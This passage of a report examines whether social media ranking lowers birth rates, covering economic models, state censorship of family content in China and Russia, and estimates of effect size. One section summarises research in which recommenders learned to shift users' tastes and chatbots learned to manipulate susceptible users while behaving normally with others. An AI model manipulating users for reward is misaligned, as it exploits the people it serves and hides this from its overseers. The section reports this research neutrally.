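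The model fits the timing of the decline poorly. It predicts a 16.1% fall in the total fertility rate of the median OECD country between 2007 and 2019, but the actual fall was 8.9%. By 2023, the prediction (17.8%) and the actual fall (18.7%) were close. The model also predicts nearly the same decline everywhere, because people in all countries buy similar phones and wage differences change the result by only one or two percentage points. Actual changes ranged from a 43% fall in South Korea to a 17% rise in Hungary and Slovakia. Fertility rose in six countries where the model predicted a fall.

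The influence of friends, on which the tipping model depends, contributes almost nothing here. By 2024, other people's phone use makes a phone only 1.7% more valuable, and leaving this out hardly changes the results. The model also omits ranking, because its price index covers devices and not what platforms do with them. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo suggest adding platforms' growing ability to hold attention as a separate influence. They note that Meta's yearly revenue per user rose from $4.34 in 2011 to $44.60 in 2023, mostly after the steepest fall in phone prices. That addition might improve the model's timing, but revenue per user also depends on advertising prices and is a poor measure of how a feed affects relationships.

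### Comparison with other parents

People may also have fewer children because other parents make each child seem more expensive. In the model by Mahler and colleagues, parents care about how well educated their children are compared with other people's children. The number of children they choose is

*n* = [*a* − *q* / (1 − *k*)] / [(1 + *a*) × *t*]

where *a* is how much they value having more children, *q* is how much they value education, *k* is the strength of comparison and *t* is the share of their time that any child takes up. With made-up values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.2 for *q* and 0.1 for *t*, the results are:

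| Strength of comparison, *k* | Children | Extra time invested in each child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.7% of parents' time |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 10.0% |

In every row of the table, parents spend a third of their time on children, but they divide it among fewer children. When all parents invest more in each child, no child gets ahead of the others, so the extra effort is partly wasted.

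Comparison also amplifies other changes. If the value parents put on education rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the number of children falls by 0.33 without comparison and by 0.42 when *k* is 0.2. The second fall is 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the first, the same formula as the social multiplier.

South Korea is the leading case because most schoolchildren there attend private lessons and fertility is the lowest in the world. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) calculate that fertility would be 28% higher if parents did not compare their children with others. Their estimate was 16% in an earlier version of the study, *Status Externalities and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Tertilt, Kim and Yum), and 15% in a 2022 draft.

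The strength of comparison in the Korean model comes from a natural experiment. Some provinces banned evening classes after 10 or 11 p.m., which mainly affected richer families, since few poorer children were in class that late. Kim and colleagues found that when the richest 15% of families spent 10% less on private education, poorer families, who normally spent about 6% of their household spending on it, also cut back by about 0.5% of their household spending. The estimate is no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for changes common to all provinces in a given year. The effect on births comes entirely from the model, because the experiment measured spending on lessons by parents of middle school children, who had mostly finished having babies. The model also describes women born between 1970 and 1975, who had 1.9 children on average, not the generation behind Korea's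 recent fertility rate of 0.72.

Mahler and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the United States using data on Facebook friendships. They measured the share of better-off people among the friends of less well-off users in each county. In 2022, a county at the 75th percentile on this measure had 53.6 births per 1,000 women, compared with 58.4 for a county at the 25th percentile. The link remained after they adjusted for other county characteristics.

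This is weak evidence about social media. The data show who is friends with whom on Facebook, but not what people saw in their feeds, and Facebook did not create most of those friendships. Counties with more civic organisations also had fewer births, and that link was considerably stronger, though clubs and charities have no obvious connection with envy of richer parents. Mahler and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and the role of social media speculation. They propose testing that role using the spread of fast internet.

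If the theory is right, ranking could affect births by changing whom parents compare themselves with. A system that promotes whatever holds attention may show families with elaborate birthday parties and private tutors more often than typical ones. Viewers might then overestimate what a child requires. Such a feed could lower births even while making children look delightful, so counting positive and negative posts about parenthood would miss the effect.

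### The low-fertility trap

In 2006, the demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed that very low fertility could sustain itself in three ways. Fewer births today mean fewer potential mothers in 25 years. Young people who grow up among small families may want small families themselves. And as the population ages, higher taxes and slower growth may leave young adults poorer than they expected, so they put off having children. They suggested that a country whose total fertility rate stayed below about 1.5 might find it very hard to recover. If they were right, even a temporary influence, such as a few years of discouraging posts, could lower births permanently.

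The first of these feedbacks reduces the number of births but not the number per woman, so the hypothesis depends on the other two. The hypothesis had some early support from German-speaking Europe, where younger adults surveyed in 2001 gave an average ideal family size of only about 1.7 children.

Since then, many countries have escaped the supposed trap. Joshua Goldstein, Tomáš Sobotka and Aiva Jasilioniene reported that the number of countries with a total fertility rate below 1.3 fell from 21 in 2003 to five in 2008, partly because the shift to later births had slowed. Mahler and colleagues find that the average rate in nine countries in Eastern and German-speaking Europe rose from 1.31 in 2000 to 1.55 in 2022. Ideal family size has also generally not fallen along with births. Among Americans, it has stayed near 2.5 since the 1970s.

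Still, these recoveries mostly stopped well below two children, and Korea has had no lasting recovery. Weil (2025), in *Discussion of "Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility"*, points out that no economic mechanism holds fertility near the replacement level in rich countries. Without such a mechanism, a lasting influence could move fertility to a new level and keep it there. This claim is more modest than the trap hypothesis because it does not imply that fertility will keep falling by itself.

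### Systems that change their users

In the models so far, the feed is an outside influence that happens to push people one way or the other. A system that learns from its users could also come to push them in a consistent direction, without anyone intending it, if changing their tastes raises the score it is trained to maximize.

Suppose a user always watches half of the family videos a system offers. The user watches only 40% of videos about dating disasters at first, but 70% after seeing ten of them. A system rewarded only for the next view will offer family videos. Over 100 recommendations, however, family videos bring 50 views, while dating disasters bring 67 (4 from the first ten and 63 from the rest). A system rewarded for total views over the whole period will therefore do better by changing the user's taste, even if it has no information about marriage or births.

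David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that even systems trained only to predict the next click can start to exploit their influence on users. This happened when the researchers added an outer training process that repeatedly copied the versions that had performed best over a longer period. Versions that shifted their users towards more predictable behaviour scored higher, so they were copied. Regularly swapping users between versions reduced the problem, because a version no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

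In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders to maximise long-term engagement, and these learned to shift users' preferences. They then used records of past behaviour to predict such shifts before deploying a new system, and penalised systems for shifts beyond a range they had defined as safe. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn positive feedback. Some learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, while behaving normally with everyone else.

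All three studies used simulated users, and the researchers chose how easily those users' tastes would change. The results therefore show that a system can find and exploit easily changed tastes where they exist, but not how changeable real people's tastes are.

There is much less evidence from deployed systems. YouTube's engineers described in 2019 how they used reinforcement learning, a method that can reward later results as well as the next click, to recommend videos. In an experiment on X, the ranked feed had a lasting influence on which accounts people followed, but the experiment did not test whether the system had learned to do this because it was rewarded for it. No published study appears to have shown a commercial recommender learning to change people's tastes because it was rewarded for doing so, let alone their wish to marry or have children.

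Hudson and Moscoso Boedo find that married Americans spend 33 fewer minutes a day on digital leisure than otherwise similar people without a partner. If marriage causes that difference, a system rewarded for viewing time over many years would gain from keeping its users single. However, systems that learn mostly from quick responses would have difficulty linking a recommendation to a wedding years later. A system is more likely to change what people enjoy watching, and any effect on family life would depend on whether those tastes affect how people live.

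### What makes effects fade

Several things weaken these effects. A feed supplies only part of what people hear about family life, because they also hear about it from parents, partners, friends and colleagues. If a feed supplies a tenth of the messages that shape someone's view of parenthood, and a ranking change makes a fifth of the feed's messages more negative, only 2% of all the messages change. Competing platforms may also be influencing people in the opposite direction.

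Influences also weaken as people get used to them. Suppose each month of gloomy posts about parenthood lowers the share of users who want a child by 1 percentage point, and half of the accumulated effect wears off each month. The effect then levels off at 2 points, however long the posts continue. If only a tenth wore off each month, it would level off at 10 points. Short experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because the effect after one month is the same in both. The Pope's 1991 visit to Brazil is a real example of an influence that faded, as it only brought some births forward.

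Users' own choices weaken the effect further, because much of the difference between two people's feeds reflects what they already wanted. Ranking could most easily influence undecided people, who may be a small share of users. But choice doesn't always protect them, because an undecided person who watches a few discouraging videos out of curiosity may get many more.

Finally, falling births can make it easier for others to have children. Mahler and colleagues note that smaller generations face less competition for college places, which should reduce the pressure on parents. Housing and childcare may also become cheaper where there are fewer families. These responses lower *b* in the multiplier formula and could make it negative. If *b* were −0.2, a direct effect of 2% would shrink to 1.7%. But cheaper housing and easier college admission would take decades, whereas friends can influence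 each other within a year or two. An effect could therefore grow for some time before it began to shrink.

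## Governments that try to steer what people see about family life

Any effect of commercial ranking on births is probably unintended, but a government can try to produce one. China's internet regulator orders platforms to remove posts that it thinks put people off marriage and children, and to control what their hot lists and recommendation systems promote. Russia fines people and organisations for promoting childlessness. Both policies are well documented, but there is no good evidence on whether either has changed how many people marry or have children.

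### China's rules on recommendation

China has had rules for recommender systems since March 2022. The rules, translated in full in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), require platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to display content that fits them prominently on front pages, hot search lists and pop-up windows. Platforms must also have a way for staff to intervene manually. The rules do not mention marriage or births.

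Under another article, platforms may not record "unlawful or harmful" keywords among a user's interests or use them to choose recommendations. If a platform classed praise of single life as harmful, it would have to ignore that a woman watched every such video to the end, which would normally lead it to show her more of them.

The rules also forbid platforms from manipulating topic lists or search rankings to influence public opinion. Because platforms must also promote mainstream values, they can apparently adjust hot lists for the state's purposes but not for their own. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations, as European law also requires of the largest platforms. But switching them off would not restore deleted posts or change what staff put on the front page.

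Fines under the rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform. The regulator can also order a platform to suspend updates, which would cost far more.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, sets the details through short campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). *Constructing Gender Antagonism* (Guan and Shang, 2026) traces how family life became a target. A December 2023 campaign covered short videos that "spread wrong values of love and marriage". The notice for a month-long campaign in January 2025 named content that deliberately advocates against marriage and having children. It listed this content under "inciting extreme confrontation", alongside extreme feminism and regional discrimination, according to Asia Business Daily's *Intention to Block the Spread of Low Birth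 Rate Trends* (2025).

*Monthlong online safety campaign kicks off* (2025), an English-language China Daily article on the Chinese government's website, doesn't mention marriage or births but gives more detail about ranking. Platforms had to set up task forces, and the regulator called for stricter control of hot search lists, recommendations, feeds and comment sections.

In September 2025 China's cyberspace regulator began a two-month campaign against hostility and pessimism, with inspections of trending topics, rankings and recommendations (Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*). A widely shared list of negative subjects included family trauma and women's hostility to unfaithful men, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025).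 Global Voices also reports that platforms removed creators associated with "lying flat", or opting out of competitive work, and promoted optimistic stories instead.

In the campaign that began on 12 February 2026, the regulator went further and named exaggerating "fear of marriage" and "anxiety about childbirth" as a main example of content that maliciously stirs up negative emotions, according to its statement as reported by Dawn (2026). Platforms had to step up round-the-clock inspections over the holiday and take more responsibility for their landing pages, search terms, recommendation algorithms and comments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Edgy Before the Holiday"...Crackdown Expands to Mentions of 'Non-marriage and Non-childbearing'* (2026). While the 2025 wording covered people who argue against having children, the new wording could also cover a mother who describes a painful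 birth or the cost of childcare, if a moderator decides she is exaggerating.

The regulator said it wanted a festive and positive holiday mood, and the same notices covered false information and low-quality AI content. The link with low birth rates comes mostly from journalists and researchers. Their inference is reasonable, because a government white paper of May 2025 made support for childbearing part of China's national security strategy (Thornton, 2026, *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing*). There is less reason to connect births with China's 2026 rules on AI companions, which aim to limit emotional dependence on chatbots. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) discusses the rules alongside the falling birth rate, but this does not show that the regulator had births in mind.

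### Enforcement on Weibo

Platforms do most of the enforcing. In June 2025, Weibo, which has 587 million monthly users, made "inciting gender antagonism" a separate ground for reporting a post. Guan and Shang report that Weibo removed about 640,000 posts and penalised more than 15,000 accounts for such content that year. The category covers every kind of dispute between men and women, including comments about car accidents, so we don't know how many of the removed posts concerned marriage or children.

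Weibo suspended the comedian Xiao Pa's account over a mild joke she posted in February 2026. She wrote that she had been in bed with a fever, and that with a husband and children she would have had to drag herself up to cook for them. Thornton reports that Weibo's moderators later said she had incited gender antagonism and created anxiety about marriage and childbirth. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, dates the post to 5 February, a week before the campaign began, and reports that posts supporting her disappeared too.

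Weibo also asks panels of users to vote on disputed posts. It published 269 of these cases between 2021 and 2025. Guan and Shang classed 83 of them as about gender, and the most common topic among these was marriage and fertility. In one case, a user was responding to news of a man who had cheated during his girlfriend's pregnancy. The user compared good men to ghosts, which everyone believes in but nobody has seen. The panel found a violation by 333 votes to 173. After such a verdict, Weibo can make a post less visible or silence the account.

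Weibo published 29 gender cases in 2022 and 5 in 2025. Guan and Shang take the decline since 2023 as a sign that the state's policy has arguably worked, but they point out that Weibo chooses which cases to publish. Weibo ran more actions against gender antagonism in 2025 than in earlier years, so the drop probably reflects changes in how it handled or reported cases rather than a calmer debate.

The regulator has also punished platforms. In September 2025 it announced penalties against Weibo, the video site Kuaishou and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. It said it penalized Weibo and Kuaishou over celebrity news and "undesirable" content, according to The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*. These penalties are therefore not evidence of enforcement on family topics.

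### Russia's ban on promoting childlessness

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's law against "childfree propaganda" on 23 November 2024. According to Meduza's *Putin bans ‘childfree propaganda’* (2024), the law sets fines of up to 400,000 rubles (about $3,800) for individuals, 800,000 for officials and 5 million for organisations, but exempts the promotion of monastic life. It covers speech in person as well as online (Inter Press Service, 2025). Officials said they wanted to raise the birth rate and defend "traditional values". International IDEA, a democracy organisation, points out in *Russia* (2024) that the law does not explicitly define what counts as propaganda.

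The first recorded fine, 50,000 rubles (about $500), went to a woman in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kyiv Post). The occupation authorities published screenshots that they attributed to her account on the social network VKontakte. One showed the film director Quentin Tarantino with a line about making movies, not babies, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Woman in Russian-occupied Crimea fined for promoting child-free lifestyle online*. The authorities said she had left her posts up after the law took effect.

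A count of fines would understate the law's reach, because people may delete old posts and avoid the subject. Zalina Marshenkulova, a Russian feminist activist living in Germany, told Inter Press Service that many people were very scared. These accounts suggest that the law punishes people for what they publish but does not regulate how platforms rank the remaining posts, whereas China's measures cover both content and ranking.

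The Moscow Times (2024) reports that legal experts warn the vague wording could restrict teaching about contraception. This side effect might affect births more than the intended effect would. In Burkina Faso, a radio campaign changed contraceptive use without changing how many children women wanted. If Russian teachers stop explaining contraception, teenage pregnancies could rise even if nobody starts wanting a larger family.

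### Why birth totals can't settle whether the measures work

Neither Guan and Shang nor Thornton estimated how the Chinese measures affected attitudes, marriages or births, and the reports on Russia cover only the law and its use. If anyone has measured an effect in either country, the work is not widely known.

Births in China fell 17% in 2025, from 9.54 million to 7.92 million. Thornton judges the country's policies for raising births a failure because the decline has continued. She may be right about the whole package, which includes subsidies, but the 2025 total is almost no evidence about the effect of the censorship campaigns. A baby conceived on the first day of the January 2025 campaign would have been born around 12 October, so that campaign could have affected births only in about the last eleven weeks of the year.

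Marriages in China also fell by about a fifth in 2024, according to the civil affairs ministry, which would lower births the following year. Births in 2024 were probably higher than usual because it was a year of the dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. Without the campaigns, births in 2025 might have fallen by slightly more or slightly less than 17%.

A rise in births would be just as hard to interpret. After China let all couples have two children, births rose to 18.5 million in 2016, then fell to 17.2 million in 2017 and 15.23 million in 2018. Many of the extra births in 2016 were probably second children that couples had been waiting to have.

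The campaigns also began everywhere in China at once, so there are no unexposed provinces for comparison. And they distort the other data a researcher might use. Gloomy posts may become rarer only because moderators delete them, and people who have seen a comedian lose her account may give more cautious answers in surveys.

The effect could go either way. If people judge what is normal from what they see, removing posts praising single life could make marriage seem more popular. But official encouragement has often met with ridicule. When the state news agency Xinhua asked readers in 2021 whether they were ready for the new three-child policy, 90% chose "not considering it at all", and the poll soon disappeared. People who answer such polls don't represent the population, so this is only weak evidence that the messages fail.

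### Platform owners and advertisers

There is much less evidence that companies have promoted views about family life on their own initiative. X is the most obvious candidate, because its owner, Elon Musk, often warns that low birth rates threaten civilisation. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Musk denied that his posts had received an abnormal boost. If the report is right, the change would have spread his posts about birth rates along with his other posts, but it would not show that X favours other people's posts supporting larger families.

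A better documented case involves paid advertising. In 2017 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a settlement with Copley Advertising, which had used phone location data to send advertisements about alternatives to abortion to women near clinics in other states. The company agreed not to do this near health facilities in Massachusetts. The case did not involve changing how a feed ranks posts, and it is unclear whether the advertisements changed any woman's decision.

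### Whether such steering is legitimate

Liang Jianzhang, the founder of the Chinese travel company Ctrip, is a prominent advocate of using media to promote births. In October 2024 he and Huang Wenzheng urged the government to work with platforms to "cultivate positive views on marriage and childbearing", Thornton reports. Liang believes that comments on major platforms against having children outnumber those in favour by ten to one.

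The case for this view is stronger than the Chinese campaigns might suggest. Governments already urge people to vaccinate their children and stop smoking, and few object. Births, like vaccinations, affect people outside the family, because today's children will pay for the pensions of adults who had no children. Americans, among others, have fewer children on average than they say is ideal. And the Chinese state spent more than three decades limiting most families to one or two children, so messages in favour of larger families could be seen as correcting a norm that the state helped create.

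The comparison with health is imperfect. Most smokers say they want to stop, but someone who doesn't want a child has no illness to treat. China's National Health Commission did present childbirth as a health matter in October 2024, in an article claiming that pregnancy makes women smarter and prevents certain tumours. Bloggers called the article misleading, and it soon disappeared. The comparison also supports only open persuasion, because a health ministry puts its name on an advertisement against smoking but doesn't delete jokes by people who enjoy cigarettes.

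In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and argue that it undermines people's ability to act for their own reasons. A woman who sees a government advertisement about the joys of motherhood can ask who paid for it and why. If a platform quietly fills her feed with happy mothers and leaves out the exhausted ones, she may think she has learned what motherhood is like, with no way to correct for the selection. Secretly arranging her feed to put her off having children would wrong her in the same way.

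China's policy is only partly hidden, since the regulator announces its campaigns but users can't see which posts are missing. Guan and Shang, who write from an openly feminist standpoint, argue that the label "gender antagonism" treats complaints about inequality as signs of bad intent and so keeps them out of the debate. This objection would apply even if the policy were fully public. If they are right, the campaigns wrong people like Xiao Pa and also keep women who are deciding whether to marry from hearing what other women have to say about marriage.

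Defenders of steering can reply that every ranking favours something. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the example of a school cafeteria. The food has to be in some order, and that order affects what children take, so whoever arranges it can't avoid influencing them. The same is true of a feed, and even a chronological one favours people who post often. A government could argue that an order designed to hold attention deserves no more respect than one that is kinder to families.

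This is a good answer to anyone who demands a neutral feed, but a weaker one to Susser and colleagues, who object specifically to hidden influence. Thaler and Sunstein themselves want people to be able to opt out easily, and they reject policies that a government would be unwilling to defend in public. A labelled panel of official family advice that users could hide would probably meet both conditions. Deleting posts fails the first because users can't restore them, and secretly changing the ranking weights fails the second.

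The point about neutrality also applies to companies. If a company found that its ranking made parenthood look much bleaker than most parents say it is, leaving the ranking unchanged would also be a choice.

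## How large could the effect of ranking be?

Any estimate of how ranking affects births has to be based on the effect of introducing a whole new medium, and on an assumption about how much of that effect a different ranking could produce. For the United States, fairly ordinary assumptions give an effect of between 0.25% and 5% of births.

### What the arrival of media did

These are the main estimates of how media and campaigns changed births:

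| Setting | Exposure | Outcome | Relative effect | Ages | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1980–91 | Arrival of Globo | Yearly chance of a birth | −6% | 15–49 | Television and its stories arrived together |
| United States, 2009–10 | *16 and Pregnant* | Teenage births | −0.4% to −4.3% | 15–19 | Births may already have been falling faster where MTV was popular |
| Burkina Faso, 2016–18 | Radio campaign on contraception | Births in the past year | −9% | Childbearing ages | One year of births; could be chance |
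| United States, 1999–2007 | Full broadband coverage | Teenage birth rate | −3% to −5% | 15–19 | The lower figure is not significant |
| Germany, 2008–12 | DSL at home | Yearly chance of a birth | +12 points, from an average of 7.2% | Highly educated women, 25–45 | Too large to be believable |
| United States, 2008–11 | AT&T coverage, and so the iPhone | Birth rate | −4.8% | 15–44 | Covered counties were richer and more urban, and there was a recession |
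| United States, 2003–19 | Full 4G coverage | Teenage birth rate | −0.7% to −62% | 15–19 | Two methods disagree enormously |

The Indian cable study is omitted because it covered too few villages to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. La Ferrara and colleagues' estimate for Globo and Myers and Hooper's estimate for the iPhone cover women of all childbearing ages, and both are close to −5%.

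Even 5% may be too high, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, 2023) notes signs of this problem in research on family policy, and research on media probably has it too.

An effect concentrated among the young would also matter less now than it did in 2007. At 2024 rates, births to women aged 15 to 19 contribute only 0.06 to the American total fertility rate of 1.60. If a new medium today had the iPhone's estimated effect at each age, the total fertility rate would fall by 0.04 to 0.05 children per woman, or 2% to 3%.

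### From a yearly chance to children per woman

Globo lowered a Brazilian woman's chance of having a baby in a given year by 0.6 percentage points. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, that adds up to 0.21 fewer children (35 × 0.006). This is probably a little high, because women under 25 showed no clear effect. The yearly chance fell by 1.07 points for women aged 25 to 34 and by 0.65 points for those aged 35 to 44. Counting only those ages gives 0.17 fewer children.

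A lifetime of exposure might do more, since the effect seemed to build up. Among women in their forties, each additional year of Globo coverage during their thirties was associated with a 0.9 percentage point fall in the yearly chance of a birth. That figure can't be extended very far, because ten years of coverage would lower the chance by 9 points, and only 5.8% of women aged 35 to 44 had a baby in an average year.

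Relative effects are a safer basis than absolute ones for comparing countries, although they may not carry over either. Brazil's total fertility rate was still 2.9 in 1991, so 0.2 children per woman was about 7% of the Brazilian rate. It would be about 13% of the American rate, so subtracting 0.2 from that rate would also be a mistake. A 6% fall in the United States would be about 0.1 children per woman.

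### An illustrative estimate for the United States

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

relative change in births = *e* × *s* × *k*

Here *e* is the effect of a medium's arrival, *s* is the share of that effect that depends on which items people see, and *k* is the share that lasts into completed family size. These are two sets of made-up but defensible values:

| | *e* | *s* | *k* | Change in births | Children per woman | Births a year |
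|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.004 | 9,000 |
| High | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 0.08 | 180,000 |

The last two columns use a total fertility rate of 1.6 and 3.6 million births a year. The births figure matches a general fertility rate of 53.8 births per 1,000 women, applied to roughly 67 million women aged 15 to 44. The births column shows the lasting change. In the low case, births would at first fall by twice as much, about 18,000 a year, until the women who had only postponed a child caught up.

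Three cases give some evidence on *k*. Brazilian women mostly responded to Globo by stopping earlier, which suggests a value near 1. The Pope's 1991 visit to Brazil only changed when women had children, which suggests a value near 0. Austria's 1990 extension of parental leave from 12 to 24 months falls in between. Hart and colleagues report that it made eligible mothers 14% more likely to have another child within three years but only 5.7% more likely within ten, so about 40% of the early effect remained.

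Nobody has measured *s*, and it matters more than the other two numbers combined. In the closest evidence, people who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day, while the alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed daily Facebook use by only 0.37 minutes. If media affected births only by taking up time, these results would put *s* below 0.01. That is probably too low, because the designers of those rankings weren't trying to hold people's attention.

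The radio trial in Burkina Faso suggests a far higher value. Airing the campaign instead of the usual programmes changed the effect of a radio on contraceptive use by about ten points. That is roughly twice the effect of having a radio at all, so *s* would be about 2. *s* can exceed 1 whenever different material has opposite effects. However, few changes to a ranking would replace as much material as that campaign did.

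With *e* at 5% and *k* at 0.5, raising *s* from 0.01 to 2 changes the estimate from 900 births a year to 180,000. The table's values for *s*, 0.1 and 0.5, are guesses within that range, and a small adjustment to a platform's weights could easily have an *s* below both.

The estimate has no social multiplier because most of the figures behind *e* compare whole towns or counties, which already includes the effect of people copying others nearby. These figures exclude influence between towns or counties, so *e* could be somewhat higher, but not by enough to justify applying the full multiplier.

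### Whether a feed could persuade more than television did

One objection to the estimate is that past media set no ceiling, because feeds are personalised and somebody could aim one at births deliberately.

Research on persuasion offers a way to test this. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, compare very different messages using the persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not otherwise have acted that way:

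persuasion rate = difference in behaviour / (difference in exposure × share not already acting that way)

Suppose a mailing reaches 10% of eligible voters, 80% of whom would have voted anyway, and raises overall turnout by 1 percentage point. The persuasion rate, which is the share of recipients who voted because of the mailing among those who otherwise wouldn't have, is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%. A small change in turnout can therefore come from a very persuasive message.

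Actual persuasion rates are usually lower. Cards mailed to voters in New Haven persuaded about 1% of those who would otherwise have stayed at home, while in-person visits persuaded 12% to 16% in two studies of local elections. When Fox News arrived on American cable systems, it persuaded about 12% of its viewers who were not already Republican voters to vote Republican, and an independent Russian channel had an effect of similar size.

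The same calculation works for births if we count not having a baby in a given year as the behaviour. In Brazil, 10% of women had a baby in an average year, and Globo lowered that share by 0.6 percentage points. If 81% of women could watch, as television ownership in 1991 suggests, the persuasion rate was about 7% (0.006 / (0.81 × 0.10)). For contraceptive use in Burkina Faso, it was about 8%. These rates are slightly below those for partisan news, so past media did not have unusually weak effects on family life.

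Suppose that a new ranking shows more videos that discourage having children to half of the American women who would otherwise have a baby in a given year. Births would fall by 0.5% if the videos were as persuasive as a mailed card, and by 5% or 6% if they were as persuasive as a partisan news channel. Both estimates depend on the assumed share of one half. A ranking that moves a few videos up a list seems closer to the mailed card. It is also much easier to persuade someone to vote in a local election than to give up having a child.

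Recent experiments with AI only partly support the idea that personal targeting makes messages much stronger. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or an AI model. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that were not tied. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

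A much larger experiment found less benefit from personal information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the models' effect on attitudes, whereas training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) argues that all kinds of people change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount when given the same persuasive information. If so, tailoring the information to each person would add little.

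So a deliberate aim may add more than personalisation does. If a feed designed to lower births were 1.5 times as effective as Globo, *e* would be 9%, close to the high case. But these experiments tested political conversations with models that are now more than a year old, and measured attitudes rather than behaviour. They didn't test a feed that chooses what someone watches every day for ten years. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) warns that persuasion research has produced few findings that generalise, so applying any of these results to births is risky.

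A feed would probably have a smaller effect than early television did. Globo mostly affected women with little schooling and few other sources of ideas about family life, and few American users are in that position.

The research that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review fits this argument. For households that had never bought a new yogurt, each extra advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. The effect on households that had tried it was a fifth as large and not statistically significant. Several studies also found diminishing returns from repeating the same advertisement. By analogy, a feed should have little influence on people who already have a child and know what it is like. It could have more influence on childless people in their twenties, particularly those who seldom spend time with small children.

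But people may not correct for how a feed selects its material. Stock analysts tend to recommend companies that do business with their own firms. In one study, large investors ignored such recommendations, but small investors bought the shares. Someone who watches fifty videos of exhausted mothers may likewise take them as a fair sample, even if they know that the app picks whatever keeps people watching.

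The evidence doesn't rule out an effect larger than Globo's, but it gives little reason to expect one from an ordinary feed that nobody has tuned to affect birth rates. The low case seems more realistic than the high one for the ranking changes companies usually make.

### How this compares with family policy

Governments spend heavily on policies whose effects fall within the same range. Hart and colleagues review these estimates:

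| Policy | Estimated effect on births |
|---|---|
| Cash benefit in Spain, 2007 | +5% over two and a half years |
| Local cash payments in South Korea | +1% to +5% |
| Cash payments in Quebec, 1988 | +12% |
| 10 percentage points more childcare coverage, Germany | +3% |
| 10 percentage points more childcare coverage, Norway | +7% in children per woman by age 35 |

In the high case, ranking would have the same effect as the Spanish benefit, or as adding about 17 percentage points to childcare coverage in Germany. In the low case, the effect would be equivalent to adding less than one point. Norway raised coverage from zero to 60% over several decades, which Hart and colleagues associate with a total increase of 44% in fertility. Nothing in the research on media suggests that ranking could have an effect that large.

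Anders (2026), in *Monetary Incentives Increase Fertility*, a brief from the Institute for Family Studies, a pro-family American think tank, gives a rule of thumb that a benefit per child worth 4% of GDP per head (roughly $3,600 in the United States) goes with about 1% more births. If the government paid the benefit once, at birth, and the effect grew in proportion to the payment, a 5% rise in births would cost about $65 billion a year. Even the 0.25% rise in the low case would cost about $3 billion a year. A ranking change costs a platform very little by comparison, so it could matter for policy even if its effect were small.

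The policy and media estimates are not exactly comparable. *Effects of policy on fertility* (Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, 2020) describes the estimates for individual policies as a lower bound, because they usually miss the influence of families who receive a benefit on those who don't. The media estimates cover whole towns and counties, so they include more of that influence. If the policy studies included it too, the effects of cash and childcare would look larger compared with that of ranking.

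Some policy effects also fade. One study of the Quebec payments found no effect on completed family size, although a later one with a longer follow-up found that the increase lasted. Myers and Hooper mention that cash benefits in general can lead some parents to have a child sooner, not to have more children. Comparing a short-run policy effect with the low case for ranking, which already allows for fading, would therefore overstate the policy's effect relative to that of ranking.

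Hart and colleagues left out policies that try to change norms about having children, partly because they thought the effects were likely to be weak. They made this judgment before their search, so it is little evidence of how well such policies work.

### Whether births are easier to lower than to raise

People can often avoid a pregnancy by using contraception more reliably, but having a child usually takes a willing partner, enough money and good health. A 2006 health insurance reform in Massachusetts made both contraception and childbirth cheaper. Hart and colleagues report that births then fell by 8% among unmarried women aged 20 to 34, for whom unplanned births are fairly common, and rose by only 1% among married women of the same age.

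Raising births is harder than it seems from simple arithmetic, because many of the women who aren't having a baby in a given year are single, still at school or already have as many children as they want, and watching videos doesn't change those circumstances. About 5.4% of American women aged 15 to 44 have a baby in a given year. A feed would have to change the decisions of one in 20 of these women to lower births by 5%, but only about one in 350 of the others to raise births by the same amount.

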